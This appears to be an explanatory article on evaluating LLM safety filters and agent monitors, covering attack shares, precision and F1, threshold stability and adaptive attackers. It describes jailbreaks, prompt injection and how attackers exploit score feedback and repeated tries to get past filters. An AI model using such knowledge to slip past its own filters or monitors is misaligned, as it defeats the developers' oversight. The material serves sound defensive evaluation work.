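# Safety Filters Under Floods of Adversarial Input: Attack Mixes, Threshold Stability and Adaptive Attackers

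## Safety filters, thresholds and floods of attacks

A safety filter is a classifier or rule that scores a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, and blocks it when the score reaches a set value, the threshold. Companies that run large language models add filters as a separate check against jailbreaks and prompt injections, because training alone does not make a model refuse every harmful request. In a jailbreak, a user phrases a request in a way that gets the model to give an answer its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an e-mail or web page that the model will process while working for someone else.

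Developers often test filters on data with far more attacks than ordinary traffic contains. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents (models that act through tools such as mail or payment services) and found test sets in which attacks or anomalies made up from 16% to 86% of the samples. Some developers who run such tests then report that the threshold is "stable". The word has several meanings, and the differences matter most when attackers start to adapt their attacks to the filter.

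### One request through the pipeline

Suppose a user types a question into a chatbot that filters both the model's input and its output. The input filter first scores the question, often with a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of harm. If the score is below a threshold, the question goes to the model unchanged. If it is at or above the threshold, the system returns a stock refusal. (Some designs block only scores above the threshold.) If the question gets through, the model writes an answer, and the output filter scores that answer before the user receives it.

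Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, represent a language model with input and output filters as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt and LLM is the model. They count an attack as successful only if the prompt passes the input filter, the answer passes the output filter, and the answer serves the harmful goal. An attack that gets past the input filter can therefore still fail, because the model may refuse or the output filter may catch the answer.

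Production systems are more elaborate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a design built at the AI company Anthropic in which the output filter computes a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word), so the system can cut an answer off halfway. When an answer stops depends on the rest of the system as well as on the score. During one round of testing, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer.

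*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic system that replaced the input filter with one that scores the answer together with the prompt, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own. The system also runs a filter that uses little compute before one that uses more. When a score crosses the first filter's threshold, the system passes the exchange to the second filter instead of blocking it, which happened to about a tenth of traffic. Such a system has two thresholds with different consequences, so a claim about "the threshold" has to specify which one.

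Raising a threshold makes a filter more permissive, but the names developers give their settings can obscure this. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, a small student project, Abdulkadir (2025) replaced the model's answer with a refusal at a score of 0.5 in "mild" mode and 0.8 in "strict" mode, so the strict mode let more through. The effect of changing a threshold depends on how many scores lie near it. In one exercise in *AI Security Literacy* (2026), a proposed school curriculum, raising a toxicity threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 on the same prompts cut the share labelled "toxic" from 35.6% to 12.4%.

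### The basic measures

The table below shows an invented test of 1,000 requests.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign requests | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The attack share, also called prevalence or the base rate, is the fraction of requests that are attacks, here 100 in 1,000 (10%). The hit rate, often called recall or the true-positive rate, is the fraction of attacks that the filter blocks, here 90 in 100 (90%). The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the fraction of benign requests that the filter blocks, here 18 in 900 (2%). Precision is the fraction of blocked requests that are attacks, here 90 in 108 (about 83%).

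The hit rate depends only on the attack row, and the false-alarm rate only on the benign row, so adding more requests of the same kinds to either row changes neither rate. Precision combines both rows, so it changes with the attack share even when the filter does not.

The condition "of the same kinds" matters because some benign requests resemble attacks, as when a programmer asks how to kill a process. Such requests are usually called hard negatives. If half of the 900 benign requests were hard negatives, the same filter at the same threshold would probably have a false-alarm rate well above 2%. Two tests with equal attack shares can therefore give different results, so a full description has to cover the attack mix: the attack share, the kinds of attack, the kinds of benign request, and how much the items repeat each other.

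Developers also use these measures to choose the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs mainly using benign traffic, so that a filter would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Abbasi and colleagues chose the score that flagged 80% of the attacks in their training data. Another common method is to choose the threshold with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate. Because precision depends on the attack share, so does the threshold with the best F1, and one chosen on an attack-heavy test is tuned to that test's mix of attacks and benign prompts. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of one such filter, also warns that the threshold with the best F1 on prompts may not give the fewest harmful answers from the whole system at a tolerable rate of refusals.

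### Two kinds of flood

An adversarial flood is a period or test in which attacks make up a large share of requests, arrive in large numbers, or both. Share and number are easy to confuse, but a test can have one without the other.

Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran one of their tests of *SelfGuard*, a filter for prompts that combine images and text, on 250 attacks and 250 benign prompts, so attacks made up half of the input. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) describes a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 724, or 4.2%, were attacks. That is nearly three times as many attacks as in the SelfGuard test, but less than a tenth of the share. The stream's designers chose the low share to resemble deployment logs, where they estimate that 3% to 10% of inputs are toxic or unsafe. Toxic input is a broader category than deliberate attack,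 so the true share of attacks in such logs may be lower.

Attackers can send many more queries. Red-teamers, who attack a system at its developer's invitation, sent 695,000 queries to one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The same number could be a very small share of the traffic on a busy public service.

When attacks make up a larger share of traffic, precision changes, and so does any threshold the system computes from recent traffic. A larger number of attacks gives attackers more chances to get through. A filter that blocks 99% of attacks will let through about 100 of 10,000, whether those 10,000 are most of the day's requests or hardly any. This estimate assumes the attacks differ from one another. If all 10,000 are copies of one prompt, a filter that always gives the same text the same score will stop all of them or none. Similarly, a test built from near-copies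 provides much less evidence than its size suggests.

### What "the threshold is stable" can mean

In one sense, a threshold is stable if its hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same when the attack share changes and the developer leaves the threshold where it is. This must be true if a higher share means only more attacks of the kinds already present, because the scores of attacks and of benign requests then keep the same distributions, and the same fraction of each reaches the threshold. Abbasi and colleagues use that assumption to calculate precision at attack shares they did not test, and they state that their attacker does not adapt to the detector. The claim is informative only where the kinds of request might change along with the share, as they well might in a real flood.

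A second meaning is stability across thresholds. It is usually tested with a threshold sweep, which recomputes a filter's results on the same test data at many thresholds. Jing and colleagues reported that F1 stayed high in their sweep for thresholds between 0.35 and 0.45, and concluded that the filter is "not overly sensitive to a single threshold choice". This is useful to a developer who worries that their threshold is slightly off, but it depends on the test data. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* notes that an easy attack set may overstate a filter's robustness to threshold changes, because when nearly every attack scores close to 1, almost any threshold will block them all. A combined figure such as F1 can also stay level while the hit rate falls, if precision rises to compensate.

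The word can also describe a self-adjusting threshold, which the system resets from recent traffic or recent errors. In some work, the threshold itself settles down. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025), a study of malware detection, reports "stable convergence" of its thresholds within a few batches of data. In other work, the threshold may keep moving while the risk it controls stays within bounds. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, describe a controller that observes the loss after each round and tightens or loosens a setting depending on whether a measure of that loss was over or under a target. They prove that the average of the worst losses stays near the target in the long run, even when an adversary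 chooses the data. The controller has to observe the losses, so for a safety filter, someone must find out which requests were harmful. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), on filters for an AI agent's tool calls, compares fixed thresholds with thresholds that the designers recalibrate as conditions shift. It too tracks risk, measuring how often the system exceeds a target.

These claims are independent. A filter's hit rate can be the same at every attack share with the threshold at 0.50, yet fall by a third when the threshold rises to 0.55. A self-adjusting threshold can keep the long-run risk on target while the hit rate varies widely from hour to hour.

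### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attackers

A fixed attack set contains attacks written or collected before the test, and it does not change in response to the filter. The attacks may be good ones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that many evaluations reuse published prompts that worked against earlier models when the prompts first came out. But nobody chose them for the filter being tested, and each is usually tried only once.

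An adaptive attacker changes the attack using knowledge of the filter or feedback from it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defense has been completely specified, limited only by the stated threat model. If the developer then changes the defense, the attacker must be allowed to adapt again.

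Studies use "adaptive" for attackers of very different strength, so it helps to check what the attacker knows, what feedback they get after each try, and how many tries they have.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) separates black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about how the system works, from white-box attackers, who know everything about it, with gray-box cases in between. It discusses adaptive attacks under the white-box heading and describes them as cases in which the analyst explicitly tracks what the attacker knows about the defenses. In practice, adaptive attackers often have only partial knowledge. The adaptive attacker in *AttriGuard* (2026), a study of defenses against prompt injection, works from a written description of the defense and cannot see the model's internals. *False Floors* (2026) has two adaptive attackers who differ only in knowledge. One must pick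 a single ready-made template for a whole pool of models, while the other knows which model it faces and can pick a template for each. Both count as adaptive, though they only choose among existing templates and do far less than an expert who studies one filter for a week.

Feedback can be a score, a yes-or-no label or just the system's reply. A score helps an attacker more than a label, because a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 shows progress while the filter is still blocking. Nasr and colleagues ran an automated search against several filters, and the search received each filter's confidence score and verdict. Many deployed systems reveal less, so an attacker has to infer the verdict from a refusal.

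*AttriGuard* allows the attacker 200 evaluations for each test case. Nasr and colleagues assume large computing resources because they want to know whether a defense can be broken at all, not how much work it takes. They mention one well-known automated method that uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to produce a single short string, so one attacker can create a flood by number.

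For this reason, an attack success rate, the fraction of attempts or of attack goals that succeed, means little unless the number of tries is also given. Suppose ten methods each beat a filter on a different tenth of a list of harmful goals. Each method has a success rate of 10%, but an attacker who can try all ten reaches every goal. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends scoring a defense by the best attack on each item rather than by the best single attack overall.

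An attacker who adapts to the filter can change the scores that attacks receive. A threshold sweep on a fixed attack set, or a count at a new attack share, treats those scores as fixed. A self-adjusting threshold can respond to the change if the system detects its errors. The question for the rest of the discussion is which kind of stability is relevant to such an attacker: stability across attack shares, stability across thresholds, or the stability of a self-adjusting threshold.

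## What arithmetic says when the share of attacks rises

A developer tests a filter on 9,800 benign requests and 200 attacks, then repeats the test at the same threshold with the same benign requests and 39,200 attacks from the same collection. Attacks now make up 80% of the input instead of 2%. Before running the second test, the developer can use arithmetic to work out which results will change greatly and which cannot change.

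### Why the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same

The hit rate is computed only from attacks, and the false-alarm rate only from benign requests. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this by describing the data in two parts: what the items in each class look like, and how common each class is. Both rates depend only on the first part, so a change in the attack share, which alters only the second, leaves them the same.

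A ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) points out that, by definition, the curve does not depend on the class ratio. According to *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018), an evaluator can discard items at random from either class without changing the curve.

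When a developer builds tests at 2%, 50% and 80% attacks by drawing at random from one pool of attacks and one pool of benign requests, the filter's block rates on attacks and on benign requests stay stable because of how the tests were built. An excellent filter, a poor one and a coin toss would all show this stability, since even a coin blocks half the attacks and half the benign requests at any share of attacks. Stable rates are a useful check that the test software works, but they are not evidence about the filter's quality.

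The measured rates will still vary a little by chance. If the true hit rate is 95%, the rate measured on a sample of 200 attacks will usually fall between 92% and 98%, while the rate measured on 39,200 will usually be within about 0.2 percentage points of the true rate. If a developer measures 93% at the low share and 95% at the high one, the difference is probably due to chance.

The argument also assumes that each request's score depends only on that request. Even if every request is of a familiar kind, a filter that considers a user's earlier requests may behave differently in a flood, and so may a system that skips a slow check when overloaded.

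The kinds of request may change too. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) discusses an evaluation of network intrusion detectors for the US defense research agency DARPA. The detectors' hit rates fell sharply on new attacks, but their false-alarm rates did not rise to match. Axelsson suspected this was because the evaluators had varied the attacks between training and testing but not the ordinary background traffic. If so, the steady false-alarm rate was weak evidence of how the detectors would handle new benign traffic.

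### Precision follows the attack share

Precision does move, and a short formula gives the amount. Let π be the attack share, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. Out of N requests, πN are attacks and the filter blocks πHN of them. The other (1 − π)N are benign and the filter blocks (1 − π)FN of those. Dividing blocked attacks by everything blocked, N cancels:

precision = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

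The formula is easier to understand in terms of the ratio of attacks to benign requests. Among blocked requests, this ratio equals the ratio in the traffic multiplied by H/F. A filter with H = 0.95 and F = 0.02 multiplies it by 47.5. If the traffic has one attack for every 49 benign requests, the filter blocks about equal numbers of each. If the traffic has four attacks for every benign request, the filter blocks 190 attacks for every benign request it blocks. The table shows this filter in the two tests described above and one in between.

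| | 2% attacks | 50% attacks | 80% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign requests | 9,800 | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Attacks | 200 | 9,800 | 39,200 |
| Attacks blocked | 190 | 9,310 | 37,240 |
| Attacks missed | 10 | 490 | 1,960 |
| Benign requests blocked | 196 | 196 | 196 |
| Hit rate | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Precision | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.995 |
| F1 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
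| Attacks among requests let through | 0.1% | 4.9% | 17% |

Precision doubles from the first column to the last, although the filter has not changed. It still turns away 196 benign users, but it misses 196 times as many attacks. This is far worse for the people who have to deal with the missed attacks, yet someone who saw only the precision figures would conclude that the filter works better under a flood.

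Axelsson's article is the standard account of the opposite case, in which attacks are very rare. It starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive vastly outnumber the sick. People tend to overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

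Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that logs 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. A detector that catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one benign event in 100,000 has a precision of 66%. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, precision is still about 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, the operator gets about 100 false alarms a day against at most two real ones, and precision is around 2%. The false-alarm rate matters far more than the hit rate in this setting. Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate has to be below one in 100,000 events for the detector to be useful, because at higher rates the security officer will learn to ignore the alarm.

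Unlike Axelsson's detector, a safety filter usually blocks input automatically, so nobody has to sort through alarms. Low precision instead causes problems in appeals, suspended accounts, or the work of any staff who review what the filter blocked. A benign user is affected by the false-alarm rate, which is 2% in all three columns.

Axelsson also looked at the opposite probability, that an event is harmless given that the detector stayed silent. With two intrusions in 100,000 events, this is so close to 1 that Axelsson saw no cause for concern. The probability falls in a flood. As the last row of the table shows, about one in 960 requests that get past the filter is an attack at the low share, compared with one in six at the high share. Axelsson mentioned much higher attack shares only to remark that an installation where intrusions reached 30% or more would have a "serious problem on its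 hands". Many tests of safety filters use only attack shares in that range.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) extends the table to lower attack shares, using a hypothetical defense against fraudulent video and voice calls that stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of legitimate calls. Its precision is 47.6% when one call in 100 is an attack, 8.3% at one in 1,000 and 0.9% at one in 10,000. Cutting the interference rate to 0.1% raises precision at one in 1,000 to 47.4%, so a tenfold drop in the attack share roughly cancels a tenfold improvement in the false-alarm rate. Ho and colleagues recommend reporting precision for a range of plausible attack shares, because operators seldom know the real one. Precision can also be low when it is calculated from measured hit and false-alarm rates. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested has a precision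 of 7.6% at a 2% attack share.

### How F1 flatters a filter on attack-heavy tests

F1 depends on the attack share because precision does. In the table, F1 rises from 0.65 to 0.97 as the attack share grows, with no change in the filter. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) also derives this effect, showing that F1 falls as the positive class becomes rarer.

A filter that blocks every request is a useful baseline. Its hit rate is 1 and its precision equals the attack share π, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). That is 0.04 at 2% attacks, 0.67 at 50% and 0.89 at 80%. At 86%, the highest share Abbasi and colleagues found in their audit, it would score 0.92.

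*PreAct-Bench* (2026) has a similar result. It tests whether models can tell from the early steps of an agent's plan that the plan will end in something unethical, as half of them do. In three of the five subject areas, Gemma3-4B, a small open model, did no better than a monitor that flags everything. It missed none of the unethical plans in those areas, but its precision, recalculated for an 8% share of unethical plans, was 0.080, the same as the share. Its average F1 of 0.667 looks mediocre but respectable because it was measured with half of the plans unethical.

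Filters with the same F1 can perform very differently. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors for coding agents on 108 runs in which the agent did something harmful and 108 clean runs. A monitor built from 847 text patterns flagged 86.1% of the harmful runs and 77.8% of the clean ones, for an F1 of 0.65. The filter in the table has the same F1 at a 2% attack share but blocks only 2% of benign requests. Felicia and colleagues calculate that if 8.1% of runs were harmful, the pattern-based monitor's precision would be 0.089. A language model judge, which flagged 95.4% of harmful runs and 5.6% of clean ones, would have a precision of 0.60.

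Those two projections may be too pessimistic. Each clean run in the small test was matched to a harmful one and carried out the same task faithfully. The larger collection that supplied the 8.1% figure consists mostly of benign runs generated separately, and if these trigger fewer false alarms, precision would be higher. The formula needs accurate values of H and F, and F has to be measured on benign requests like those in the traffic of interest.

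Brabec and colleagues show that the attack share can change which of two classifiers has the better F1. Suppose a second, more cautious filter blocks 80% of attacks and 0.1% of benign requests. At a 2% attack share, its F1 is 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the first filter in the table. At 50%, the second filter scores 0.89 and the first scores 0.96. A developer could therefore favor either filter by choosing the share of attacks in the test. Brabec and colleagues warn about this kind of cherry-picking and recommend plotting F1 against the attack share.

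Accuracy, the fraction of all requests that the filter handles correctly, has the opposite weakness. In the 2% column the filter is right on 97.94% of requests, but a filter that blocked nothing would be right on 98%. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett give the extreme case of 999 ordinary items for each unusual one, where always guessing "ordinary" is 99.9% accurate.

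An attack-heavy test is still a good way to measure the hit rate, which needs a lot of attacks. Brabec and colleagues argue against the common advice to thin a test set until its class shares match the real ones. Thinning throws away data, and an evaluator can instead measure H and F on whatever data gives the smallest errors, then put any share of attacks into the formula.

The errors that matter here are relative. Brabec and colleagues prove that the uncertainty in precision, at any share, is no greater than the larger of the relative uncertainties in H and F. A small F is hard to measure with low relative error. If a filter blocks 5 of 250 benign requests, the estimate of F is 2%, but the data are compatible with values from about 0.7% to 4.6%. With a 2% attack share and a hit rate of 0.95, precision could then be anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 0.75. Only more benign requests narrow this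 range, even if the test already includes tens of thousands of attacks.

### The threshold that costs least

So far the threshold has stayed fixed. Whether it should stay fixed when attacks become more common depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Call the cost of blocking a benign request C_FP and the cost of missing an attack C_FN, and count correct decisions as free. Provost and Fawcett write the expected cost per request as

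π(1 − H)C_FN + (1 − π)F·C_FP

To find the best rule, consider all the requests that receive one particular score. Letting them through costs π × C_FN × (how common the score is among attacks). Blocking them costs (1 − π) × C_FP × (how common it is among benign requests). Blocking is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

likelihood ratio ≥ (1 − π)C_FP / (π·C_FN)

where the likelihood ratio is the score's frequency among attacks divided by its frequency among benign requests. A ratio of 10 means that the score is ten times as common among attacks. If higher scores go with higher ratios, as they should in a sensible filter, this rule amounts to a threshold on the score.

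The likelihood-ratio cutoff for blocking a request is proportional to (1 − π)/π, where π is the share of requests that are attacks. This expression is 49 when the share is 2% and 0.25 when it is 80%, so the cutoff falls by a factor of 196 if the harms of a missed attack and a false block stay the same. If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false block, the cutoff falls from 4.9 to 0.025. At an 80% share, it would then be worth blocking even a request whose score is 39 times as common among benign requests as among attacks.

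Suppose, as an idealized case, that the scores of attacks and benign requests follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the current threshold gives H = 0.95 and F = 0.02. If a missed attack does about 23 times as much harm as a false block, this threshold minimizes total harm when 2% of requests are attacks. When 80% are attacks, the threshold that minimizes harm is much lower, and it would stop 99.9% of attacks but also about 27% of benign requests. For the flood in the table, moving the threshold would cut total harm from around 45,300 units to 3,600, where one unit is the harm from one false block.

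Few operators would accept blocking a quarter of their legitimate users. An operator who refuses is implicitly treating C_FN and C_FP as variable, and they may well be. If a flood consists of thousands of requests for the same harmful answer, the thousandth leak probably does less additional harm than the first, so C_FN falls. If blocking a quarter of all users would drive them away for good, C_FP rises with the number of false blocks.

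Some thresholds on a probability should not change when the share of attacks rises. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows that if the score is the true probability that a request is an attack, the best threshold depends only on costs. If correct decisions cost nothing, that threshold is C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). The attack share affects the score instead. Elkan also proves how the probability for a given item must change when only the base rate changes. Suppose a filter is well calibrated on data that is half attacks and gives a request 0.9. The true probability that the request is an attack is about 0.16 in traffic with 2% attacks and 0.97 in traffic with 80%.

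Most safety filters do not adjust their scores for the share of attacks in their traffic. They score only the text, so the same text gets the same score on a quiet day and during a flood. The raw-score threshold that minimizes expected loss therefore has to change as the share of attacks rises.

A report that the best threshold was the same at 2% and 80% attacks therefore needs an explanation, and several are possible. The developer may have chosen the threshold by a rule that ignores the attack share, such as the highest hit rate with at most 1% of benign requests blocked. Provost and Fawcett discuss this rule as the Neyman-Pearson criterion. It is a reasonable choice, but by definition it gives the same threshold at any attack share, because neither rate depends on that share. Or the developer may have tried only a few thresholds, say 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and missed a shift in the optimum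 between them.

Another possibility is that the test set is easy, which makes a filter look insensitive to its threshold here, as it does in a threshold sweep. If nearly all attacks score above 0.95 and nearly all benign requests score below 0.05, the cutoff on the likelihood ratio can fall 196-fold without changing the decisions on those requests. That would be a strength if it held for the requests the filter will meet in use. But an attacker who can lower an attack's score even moderately will produce requests that score between 0.05 and 0.95, where the position of the threshold affects which requests are blocked.

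### How much a test without misses can prove

A filter that blocks every attack in a large test set may still miss others. Suppose it blocks all n attacks, and the attacks are independent draws from the kind of traffic that the developer cares about. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)^n. The upper end of a 95% confidence range for p is the largest miss rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time. It solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and is very close to 3/n when n is large.

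If a filter misses none of 250 test attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If it misses none of 1,000, the rate could be as high as 0.3%, which would mean nearly 120 misses in a flood of 39,200 attacks. To support a claim that the filter misses fewer than one attack in 10,000, a developer would need to test it on about 30,000 independent attacks without a miss.

Independence is hard to achieve because developers often build large attack sets by generating variants of a small number of originals. To correct for this, a developer can use the design effect from survey statistics, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per original and ρ is the correlation between results for variants of the same original.

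If a test uses 20 templates with 50 variants each, and the correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5. The 1,000 attacks then carry as much information about the average hit rate as 1,000 / 25.5, or about 39, independent ones. A test without misses would rule out only miss rates above roughly 8%, rather than the 0.3% for 1,000 independent attacks. At this correlation, even a million variants of each of the 20 templates would carry no more information than 40 independent attacks, while adding another 20 templates would double the information.

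The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. It cannot be estimated from a test with no misses, because the results do not vary. To estimate it, the developer needs results from an earlier version of the filter, or from a weaker filter on the same attacks. Without them, it is safest to report the number of templates next to the number of attacks, and to use the number of templates as the sample size when the variants are close copies.

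The runs in *StepShield* come from a catalog of 127 incident patterns, and Felicia and colleagues used new patterns for their 216-run test so that the monitors could not benefit from having seen them. But their confidence ranges for the harmful runs use a sample size of 108, which treats every run as independent. If several runs share a pattern, the true ranges are wider.

Even when the test attacks are sampled independently, the 3/n bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the test. It does not cover an attack that someone designs afterward with knowledge of the filter.

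### Many tries at one goal

The hit rate counts requests, whereas an attacker usually cares about a goal, such as getting one particular harmful answer, and may not mind failing many times on the way. If each try has a chance p of getting through and the tries are independent, the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For a filter with a hit rate of 95%, p is 0.05. Ten tries then succeed with a probability of 40%, 50 tries with 92% and 100 tries with more than 99%. (In a complete system, where this filter is only one obstacle, p would be smaller.)

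The 39,200 attacks in the table could be 50 tries at each of 784 goals. The filter would still block 95% of the attacks, as it did at the 2% share, but attackers would reach about 724 of the goals at least once. If the 200 attacks in the smaller test were single tries at 200 different goals, attackers would reach ten of them. The hit rate can therefore stay at 95% while the share of goals that attackers reach rises from 5% to 92%.

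The formula also shows that a filter with no misses in testing may still be vulnerable to an attacker who can try many times. A developer who sees no misses in 1,000 independent attacks can rule out miss rates above 0.3%. The *AttriGuard* study allowed 200 tries for each test case. With that many tries and a miss rate of 0.3%, an attacker would succeed at least once about 45% of the time.

Real tries are not independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the danger. An exact repeat of a blocked prompt is usually blocked again, and some goals are harder than others. An average miss rate of 5% could mean that every goal has a 5% chance on each try, or that 5% of the goals always get through and the rest never do. In the second case a thousand tries are no better than one, and the formula greatly overstates the danger. An operator who suspends accounts after a few blocked requests also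 limits the number of tries.

If an attacker learns from failures, the formula errs in the opposite direction. Each refusal reveals something about what the filter reacts to, so p can rise from one try to the next, and the attacker may succeed much sooner than the formula predicts from the first few attempts. How fast p rises depends on the filter, the feedback and the attacker's skill, and measuring it requires experiments that let attackers make many tries.

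## How test suites mix attacks and benign requests

The calculations above take the attack mix as given, but whoever builds a test chooses it. They set the share of attacks, the attack families and the number of variants of each. They also choose the ordinary benign requests and hard negatives, decide how to handle duplicates and order the requests, and set the threshold before or after seeing the test data. Each of these choices can change the results even when the filter stays the same.

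### Setting the attack share

Test suites can get a realistic share of attacks by sampling real traffic. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled the first messages that users sent to a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna over two weeks in spring 2023. Of the 10,166 messages in the final set, 7.10% are toxic and 1.75%, or about 178, are jailbreaks.

Harmful messages make up a larger share of the ToxicChat test than of the demo's traffic. To save labor, Lin and colleagues ran part of the sample through the Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, and accepted 4,668 low-scoring messages as harmless without reading them. They then evaluated detectors only on the messages that people had labeled. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) tested their own filter on ToxicChat and list 362 harmful prompts (12.7%) and 2,491 benign ones, which is consistent with the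 human-labeled part of the test half. Leaving out the most obviously harmless messages nearly doubled the harmful share, and a false-alarm rate measured on the rest is probably higher than the rate on all of the demo's traffic.

Most builders collect or write harmful and benign prompts separately and choose the share of each. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* to find models that refuse harmless questions. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) built *JailbreakBench* as a common basis for comparing jailbreaks and defenses. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built the NotInject set to find filters that react to single suspicious words. The table compares these sets with ToxicChat and Rao and colleagues' WildGuardTest.

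| Test set | Counts from | Harmful | Benign | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, all messages | Lin and colleagues | about 722 | about 9,444 | 7.1% |
| ToxicChat, as a filter test | Rao and colleagues | 362 | 2,491 | 12.7% |
| WildGuardTest | Rao and colleagues | 754 | 945 | 44% |
| XSTest | Röttger and colleagues | 200 | 250 | 44% |
| JailbreakBench | Chao and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 50% |
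| NotInject | Li and Liu | 0 | 339 | 0% |

Rao and colleagues give a second count for WildGuardTest of 810 harmful and 946 benign prompts. These total 1,756, more than the 1,725 items they started with, so the first count is more likely to be right.

"Harmful" has a different meaning in almost every row. In ToxicChat it covers any toxic message, and in XSTest it means an undisguised harmful question. The harmful entries in JailbreakBench are goals, and an attacker still has to find a prompt that achieves each one. WildGuardTest contains 413 direct harmful requests, 341 harmful requests disguised with jailbreak tactics, and 455 benign prompts disguised in the same way. A filter that reacted only to jailbreak style would block 796 prompts in that set, and one that reacted only to harmful content would block 754. The attack share is 44% if every harmful prompt counts as an attack, and 20% if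 only the 341 that are both harmful and disguised count.

The share of attacks in a test suite can also be a by-product of other decisions. At IBM Research, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) pooled public datasets to compare fifteen defenses in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*. They took at most 2,000 random prompts from the test portion of each dataset and removed duplicates, which left 1,844 malicious prompts among 11,387, or 16%. No attack collection was large enough to reach the limit, so it only cut big benign collections such as UltraChat, whose test portion has more than 50,000 prompts. Without the limit, malicious prompts would have made up about 3% of the pool.

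Zizzo and colleagues built a second pool from datasets they had kept out of training. Of its 10,703 prompts, 376 (3.5%) are malicious. One of their classifiers, a fine-tuned version of the small language model DeBERTa, had a precision of 0.978 on the first pool and 0.533 on the second. The lower attack share explains only a small part of this drop. Calculated from the published figures, the classifier's false-alarm rate rose from about 0.4% to 2.9% on the unfamiliar benign prompts. If it had stayed at 0.4%, precision on the second pool would have been about 0.89.

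*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* uses a stream of 17,297 prompts and, unlike most test suites, sets the share of attacks, 4.2%, to match deployment. The prompts themselves are less typical of real traffic. Every attack is a harmful request followed by a string of text that an algorithm has optimized. The benign prompts were chosen for their unusually high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Simple detectors use high perplexity to identify optimized strings, so the stream is a demanding test for them, but precision measured on it may not carry over to a service with ordinary users and a wider range of attacks.

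### Eleven evaluations of agent-hijacking detectors

Abbasi and colleagues audited studies of detectors that check an AI agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has taken control of the agent. They found eleven studies up to September 2026 and calculated attack shares from the class counts in each. Eight have test sets that mix attacks or anomalies with benign runs, and in five of these the share is between 44% and about 50%. The lowest share, 16.5%, comes from a detector called Skynet, whose other test sets go up to 59.0%. The highest, 86.3%, comes from one called MCPShield.

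None of the eleven studies varied the attack share alone. Several used test sets with different shares, but those sets could also differ in their attacks and benign runs, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the share. All eight studies with mixed test sets report some form of F1, which rises with the attack share, so readers cannot use it to rank detectors from different studies.

Only one of the eleven studies tested attackers who adapt. It describes Praetor, a firewall that restricts an agent to patterns of normal behavior, and it reports the success rate of attacks separately from the failure rate of benign tasks, so neither rate depends on the share of attacks in the test suite. The other ten studies tested fixed attacks. Six of the eleven included no test on data from a second benchmark or source.

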